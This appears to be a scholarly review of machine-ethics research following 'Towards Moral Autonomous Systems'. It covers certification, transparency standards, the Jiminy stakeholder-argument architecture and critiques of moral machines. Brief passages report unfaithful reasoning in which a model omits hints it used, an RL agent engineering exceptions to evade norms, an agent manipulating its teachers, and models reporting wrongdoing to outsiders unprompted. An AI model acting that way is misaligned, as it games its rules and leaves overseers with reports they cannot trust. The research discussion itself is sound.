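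The authors doubt that the standard suits other machines. Aircraft fly in a controlled environment, but one accident can kill hundreds of people, while cars carry fewer people through much messier surroundings. The authors therefore suggest considering the severity of accidents and the number of people involved, as well as how often accidents happen. (They overstate the contrast by saying that any malfunction in the air is certainly fatal to everyone on board. Airliners can land safely after losing an engine.) Aviation regulators already take severity into account by requiring a lower probability for failures with worse consequences.

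Proofs could reduce the need for testing, but the authors concede two limits. Engineers need a symbolic representation of what a machine has learned before they can formally verify it. Complete, complex systems also cannot be fully verified, so a proof will usually cover only part of a system. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) concludes from the success of proofs about symbolic programs that designers should give a system's main decisions to symbolic components.

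The limit on learning turned out to be slightly too strict. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that proved properties of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance without first turning the networks into rules. But those properties concerned numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. It is much harder to write "do not harm people" as a condition on the pixels of a camera image.

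Charisi and colleagues would let the regulator, manufacturer or user decide how much risk to accept, as long as whoever decides knows how thoroughly the system was checked. This is reasonable for someone buying a robotic floor cleaner, but less so for a driverless car, because some of the risk falls on pedestrians who had no part in the decision.

### Comparing machines with ethicists

The paper discusses the ethical Turing test for systems that learn. A machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a run of the test on GenEth with five ethicists. The ethicists' agreement with the program ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. The most contested question was whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's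 mind.

Passing the test shows that the machine agrees with a particular panel about the dilemmas chosen for the test, but not why it decided as it did. Two care robots might both keep reminding a patient to take a medicine, one because missing a dose is dangerous and the other because its maker sells the medicine. They would get the same score until a case came up in which those reasons called for different actions. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to the test partly for this reason and argued for verification instead. Winfield and colleagues agree, and also want new ethical machines to have a probationary period during which people review every ethical decision.

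Researchers can now run moral tests on language models at a much larger scale, usually without a panel of ethicists. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant material, such as emotional stories or old chat logs, and measured how similar the new lists were to the originals. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The added material often changed the number of features in a list but mostly didn't change their meaning. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. For example, a model could be perfectly stable while overlooking consent in every case.

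Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested social pressure instead. They told nine older models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. At its strongest, misleading pressure overturned 37.1 per cent of the models' correct moral answers, and helpful pressure corrected 36.8 per cent of their wrong ones. On factual questions the figures were 31.8 and 40.2 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models distinguish helpful pressure from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

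The moral result has a simpler explanation. Even without pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two options. If chance determines whether an answer counts as correct, pressure in either direction should have about the same effect. The experiment is better evidence that the answers are unstable, which is a problem for any certificate based on a machine's test answers.

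### Certification in layers

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. It proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers and considering how to certify each one separately. The reactions layer handles immediate control, such as keeping a car in its lane. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the traffic code. The principles layer contains general priorities for situations that the rules don't fit, such as when a car has to cross briefly to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

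The division lets inspectors use different evidence for different layers. Regulators have long experience of testing conventional control systems, which resemble the reactions layer. Engineers can check formally whether a program follows explicit rules, and Dennis and colleagues did much the same for a ranked list of principles. Inspectors could also find out why a machine did something. For example, Fisher and colleagues point out that a car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit, which would need correcting, or because it judges that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident.

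In 2020, however, most standards contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, and nobody could turn a written standard directly into a specification that a tool could check. Some newer systems may not have these layers. A robot controlled by a language model, for example, may have no separate component that contains its rules.

### Who needs to see what

Certified machines will still go wrong sometimes, and people will want to know why. Charisi and colleagues argue that different people need different kinds of transparency.

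Users should not have to discover a machine's ethics by trial and error. The authors suggest that a care robot could offer a few preset ethical options and explain what would happen under each, although many users would probably keep the default. They also propose a "Why did you do that?" button that would make the robot explain its last action. A robot that simulates the results of its actions, like Winfield's, could also show users what it would do in other situations.

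Slavkovik and her coauthors imagine an Ethics Markup Language, a standard format for a machine's ethical rules that would let a regulator's inspector read them from the machine itself. The format would suit a ranked list of principles but not a neural network. It does not seem to have become a standard.

Accident investigators would have an ethical black box. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store a robot's data, but it would also record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident. Lawyers and expert witnesses would need these records and an explanation of how the reasoning works, which manufacturers might regard as a trade secret. The public needs enough information to decide which machines it wants. The authors add that if a society is to have confidence in the ethics of driverless cars, it should accept some collective responsibility for those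 ethics.

Several of these proposals have made progress. In 2020, Vincent Koeman, Dennis and colleagues published a prototype of the button for the family of programs that includes the aircraft's. Their software logs events, traces an action back to the goals and beliefs that led to it, and puts the result into ordinary English. It can do this because such programs have explicit goals and beliefs. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for black boxes in social robots.

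The engineering association IEEE published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, in the same year. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. These groups are close to those listed in "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems". For users, the middle levels include answers to "Why did you do that?" and "What would you do if…?" Compliance is voluntary unless a buyer or regulator demands a particular level.

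The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically and to come with enough information for the organisations using them to interpret their output. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal kept the August 2026 date for the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

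Cars are mostly outside the Act's duties for high-risk systems because they have their own approval rules. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a device that records when the system switches on or off and when it prompts the driver to take over. These records help show whether the driver or the system was driving, but unlike an ethical black box, they don't show how the system reached a decision.

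### Can a simple explanation be true?

The authors call transparency a key requirement for ethical machines, but this is in tension with their account of explanation. A complex system may weigh a million features of its input, and a person can follow only a few of them. The authors conclude that any human-friendly explanation must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", and compare it to telling children that babies come from a shop. They nevertheless propose a button that gives simple explanations.

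Their conclusion is too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The car braked because a cyclist pulled out" leaves out nearly everything that happened in the car's software, but it is still true if the car detected the cyclist and would not otherwise have braked. The story about the shop is different because it gives a cause that had nothing to do with the result.

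Machines can give that kind of explanation too, particularly if they compose it afterwards. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested language models that write out their reasoning on questions that included hints to the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time, so reasoning that looked like an explanation often left out something that had changed the answer. Users therefore need some assurance that a short explanation matches what happened inside the machine, and investigators need records that don't depend on the machine's account.

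Lawmakers and courts have faced the same problem. Charisi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the EU's data protection regulation would create a "right to explanation", although lawyers disagreed about whether it did. In a later case, a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court added that a complex formula would not be enough.

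## How later researchers have cited and used the paper

Researchers have cited "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" for its terminology and for a problem it left open, which is whose values a machine should follow.

Badea (2021), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, cites "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" in passing for the distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches and for the view that designers will need to combine them. In the last version of their paper, Charisi and colleagues made the slightly weaker claim that symbolic and soft methods could complement each other.

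Badea's program, MARS, shows why the open problem matters. It scores each action by the values it promotes (+1) or goes against (−1), and compares the scores on the most important level of values first. In the worked example, Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He can survive by taking some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property, and leaving it scores the reverse. If Hal's life is on the top level by itself, he takes the insulin. If both lives share the top level, their scores cancel out whatever he does, so the property score decides and he leaves the insulin. MARS works equally well with either ranking, so somebody has to choose which one it uses.

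### A collection of dilemmas

In *Cake, Death, and Trolleys* (2018), Bjørgen, Dennis, Slavkovik and six colleagues argued that some ethical dilemmas could serve as benchmarks for autonomous systems, and they set up a prototype of an open online repository for collecting them. This approach is close to the 2017 paper's proposal to specify ethical behaviour through example scenarios.

A benchmark normally has known correct answers, though, and a dilemma is usually interesting because people disagree about the answer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that dilemmas have appropriate uses in machine ethics, but that using trolley-style problems to validate driverless cars is a misuse that could have catastrophic consequences. Philosophers often compare two dilemmas to find out which detail changes people's judgment. If a car gives the majority's answer to both, that doesn't prove that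 it can drive safely or that the majority is right.

One case from the repository became the main example in a later project. In it, a smart home has cameras and an air-quality system that checks for dangers such as carbon monoxide. The system detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, and possessing marijuana is illegal under local law. The home can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police.

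### The Jiminy architecture

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) show how a machine could combine the moral views of several stakeholders. They cite the 2017 paper for the idea that machine morality should take account of all stakeholders. They describe stakeholders as everyone affected by the system, which is broader than the 2017 list of designers, users and regulators. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet proposed a way to integrate the stakeholders' values.

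Their design, named after Pinocchio's cricket companion, represents each stakeholder inside the machine with a software "avatar". If all the stakeholders agree that an available action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise the avatars put forward arguments. The smart home has three stakeholders: the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Their norms and the house's observations produce five arguments.

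| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents. Once they know, it should not call the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police. | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The house should do good to customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it. | Good to consumers, privacy |
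| D | Child | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that it is illegal. | None |
| E | Sensors | The smoking is recreational. | None |

The legal argument, B, conflicts directly with A and C, the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer, so B attacks both and both attack B. The child's argument attacks only B's inference that the behaviour is illegal because a child is smoking, and leaves the fact that a child is smoking undisputed. The sensor reading then attacks the child's argument by contradicting its assumption about a medical purpose.

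The machine now looks for sets of arguments that it can accept together, using a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. No argument in such a set may attack another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack the outsider back. The set must also be as large as these conditions allow. Nothing attacks the sensor reading, so it belongs to every such set and the child's argument belongs to none. That leaves two possibilities:

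- **{B, E}**: the house calls the police.
- **{A, C, E}**: the house does not call the police.

If the house had observed that the smoking was medical, there would have been no dilemma. The child's argument would have defeated the legal one, leaving only the arguments against calling the police. Deciding by argument has an advantage over voting, because one relevant fact can settle the matter whichever stakeholder raises it. Liao and colleagues explicitly reject a majority poll. In this case, a poll would have gone two to one against calling the police.

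### How the ranking decides

To choose between the two sets, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of the values:

legality > responsibility > privacy > autonomy > good to consumers > health

The set that leads to a police call rests on legality and health. The other rests on responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Comparing them requires a rule for turning a ranking of single values into a ranking of sets, and the paper considers two. For sets of values X and Y:

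- **"Democratic" rule**: X is at least as good as Y if, for every value in Y, X contains a value ranked at least as high.
- **"Elitist" rule**: X is at least as good as Y if Y contains some value that every value in X equals or outranks.

When all the values are in a single ranking, as here, the democratic rule amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule to comparing the lowest. Neither rule involves counting stakeholders. Legality ranks highest, so under the democratic rule the house calls the police. Under the elitist rule the sets tie, because both contain health, the lowest-ranked value.

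The tie is odd because giving an additional reason weakened the parents' case. If their norms had not mentioned health, the lowest value on their side would have been "good to consumers", which outranks health, and the elitist rule would have kept the police out. The democratic rule avoids this problem, but it ignores everything below the top value. If privacy ranked above legality, the same five arguments would lead the house to keep quiet.

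The arguments reduce the number of options, and the ranking determines the final choice. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre did not want a machine that always puts the law above the other stakeholders, but in the smart home, ranking legality first gives the same result as such a machine would under the democratic rule. They name the choice of ranking as one of two major challenges for future research and suggest that it may need another layer of argument. They also expect certification authorities to supply values and priorities when approving a system, and would let users set the order where little is at stake. It's not obvious that the smart home is such a case, because a teenager may have a lot at stake when the house can call the police.

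The other major challenge is fairness. A stakeholder who sees everyone else's norms before submitting their own might be able to write them to win. Fairness also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. The child has the most to lose but shares an avatar with the parents, much as the 2017 paper put owners and users in one group.

Even with a fair ranking, the design requires the manufacturer and the users to write down their norms, and the house to turn sensor readings into statements such as "a child is smoking marijuana". The avatars must also construct arguments for situations that nobody described beforehand, and Liao and colleagues had no worked-out method for this.

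The design does better on explanation. The house can report that it called the police because a minor was smoking marijuana, which is illegal, and give its reason for rejecting each opposing argument. Liao and colleagues argue that a formal proof may satisfy a regulator but doesn't explain a decision to ordinary people. The house's explanation can also be faithful to its reasoning, because the arguments it cites produced the decision.

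Liao, Pardo and colleagues developed the design further in *The Jiminy Advisor* (2023). Their version resolves a dilemma in up to three steps. It first examines how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another. If that isn't enough, it combines their norms, since what one stakeholder knows may help to resolve a conflict between others. Only if both steps fail does it apply rules that decide which stakeholder takes precedence in the particular context. The system may therefore often avoid ranking the stakeholders, but someone still has to write the rules for the last step. The University of Luxembourg also lists two later projects, DJ4ME and Dialogue Jiminy.

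### Jiminy as the conscience of a learning machine

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), connects Jiminy to a machine that learns by trial and reward. It builds on an earlier system by Emery Neufeld, in which the learner continually estimates how much reward each action will bring and how many norms it will violate. The learner discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and chooses the most rewarding of the rest. If no action is within the limit, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz replaces the part that detects violations with an advisor based on Jiminy and tests the result in simulated taxi environments with norms such as a ban on speeding.

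Alcaraz's system is a hybrid in the sense of the 2017 revision, when Slavkovik and coauthors knew of no implemented example. It uses explicit reasoning to determine whether a norm applies, and learning to find a way to do its task without violating that norm. Writing every exception by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the stakeholders' arguments from data.

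Exceptions create a new difficulty, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. The agent may learn to bring about situations in which a norm does not apply. For instance, a taxi that is allowed to speed when it carries a sick passenger might look for sick passengers so that it can speed without a recorded violation. Armstrong's agent similarly got around its instructions by manipulating its teachers' answers. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance during training.

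According to the thesis, Jiminy's transparency may also make manufacturers reluctant to give an avatar their real reasons, because it might reveal how a product works or what they have agreed with other firms.

Most of this work comes from a small group of connected researchers. Slavkovik co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the Jiminy papers. Leendert van der Torre, who also co-wrote the Jiminy papers, supervised Alcaraz's thesis, and Slavkovik was on its examining committee. This research shows that the 2017 paper's question about stakeholders was productive, but it is not evidence that manufacturers have adopted the answer.

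### When a machine should report someone

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the smart home case but doesn't cite the 2017 paper. The case was less hypothetical by then, as Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had published a test in 2025 of how likely language models are to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to.

Slavkovik and colleagues observe that at least two parties control a machine. Its producer can monitor it and change how it works, while its user can adjust some of its behaviour but usually cannot inspect its inner workings. They favour very strong privacy at home, which in Jiminy's terms would mean ranking privacy higher. They reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports about the producer and treat reports about users as exceptions to confidentiality, like those doctors sometimes have to make.

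Their main example of a useful report concerns website consent banners. Researchers have found that some sites collect data even when the visitor has not consented. A machine could detect this and report it to the producer, then to an auditor if nothing changed, and eventually to users and regulators.

In the formal version of the proposal, a report counts as protected whistleblowing only if the machine had privileged access to the information, makes a serious allegation that fits the reliable evidence, and uses an authorised channel. The report normally goes first to the company's compliance department, but may go straight to an independent auditor or regulator if the matter is urgent. An institution replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym and investigates. If the machine emails a journalist instead, the institution treats the email as an unauthorised disclosure.

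These rules are meant to prevent what Slavkovik and colleagues call "random snitching". They also let the accused company respond first, which could help it correct a mistake or hide deliberate wrongdoing, so it matters a great deal how quickly a report is escalated if the company does nothing. Producers would have little reason to build such machines voluntarily, because the reporting channel costs money and could give attackers access. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore ask governments to take a position.

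### Should anyone build moral machines?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the assumption behind all of this, that building ethics into machines is a good idea. They defined an artificial moral agent as a machine that can reason morally, and examined the usual reasons for building one, including that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, could be trusted by the public and might reason better than people do. They found none convincing, and concluded that commercial development should stop until someone provided better reasons.

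Their argument about harm is the most relevant to the 2017 paper. A machine that works where people may get hurt needs to be safe, but it can work there without any moral reasoning. A lawnmower that stops its blades when someone lifts it prevents injuries but has no ethics. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questions whether machines need an ethics just because they act in ethically relevant ways. It adds that weak definitions of machine ethics may set too low a bar for "having an ethics", while strong ones may describe machines that do not exist.

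This objection counts more against the vocabulary of "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" than against its engineering. A rule that a car must drive at walking pace near children could come from an ordinary safety manual, and regulators would want to verify it whatever it was called. The black box and the "Why did you do that?" button would also be useful in a machine that nobody considers a moral agent. The objection is stronger against the paper's suggestion that a learning system becomes a moral agent, "if only in the narrowest sense of the word", and against its request for a scale of moral agency. Charisi and colleagues themselves wondered whether moral agency was the wrong concept for machines.

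Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that trust should be placed in the people and companies behind a machine. "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" is open to this criticism because it proposes that trust play a considerable part in choosing a machine's ethical theory. It cites research in which many people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but did not want to ride in one. Still, it distinguishes trust from ethics and warns that marketing or a "benevolent" appearance can make users trust a machine too much. Certification and accident records fit van Wynsberghe and Robbins's view quite well, since outsiders can use them to judge the manufacturer.

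Stephen Cave and colleagues, in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), accepted good reasons to pursue the field but described four risks. Ethical machines could fail or become unethical. They could push aside other value systems. Researchers might create machines with moral claims on us. People who rely on moral machines might lose some of their own capacity for moral judgment.

"Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" had already discussed failure and misuse, and its worry about "cultural imperialism" is close to the risk about value systems. Jiminy partly reduces that risk by letting stakeholders bring different moral theories, though whoever writes the ranking could reintroduce it. The 2017 paper does not consider machines with moral claims, and its discussion of the abuse of AI systems specifically excludes mistreatment of the kind that a person or an animal can suffer.

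The risk to human judgment is the hardest for their proposals to avoid. If the smart home calls the police, the parents never get to decide how to handle their child. Even if the home is set to leave the decision to them, someone chose that setting, and parents who keep the default may never have thought about it.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Adam Poulsen and other machine ethicists, including Winfield and the Andersons, answered van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Each contributor replied separately to the reasons in the critique. They disagreed about several of these reasons, so refuting one does not refute the whole field. They agreed that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value, which is compatible with much of the critique, since it was aimed at commercial products. Winfield's experiments with small robots in an arena taught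 researchers something about dilemmas without putting the public at risk, but a company would need a much better reason to sell a robot with the same rule.
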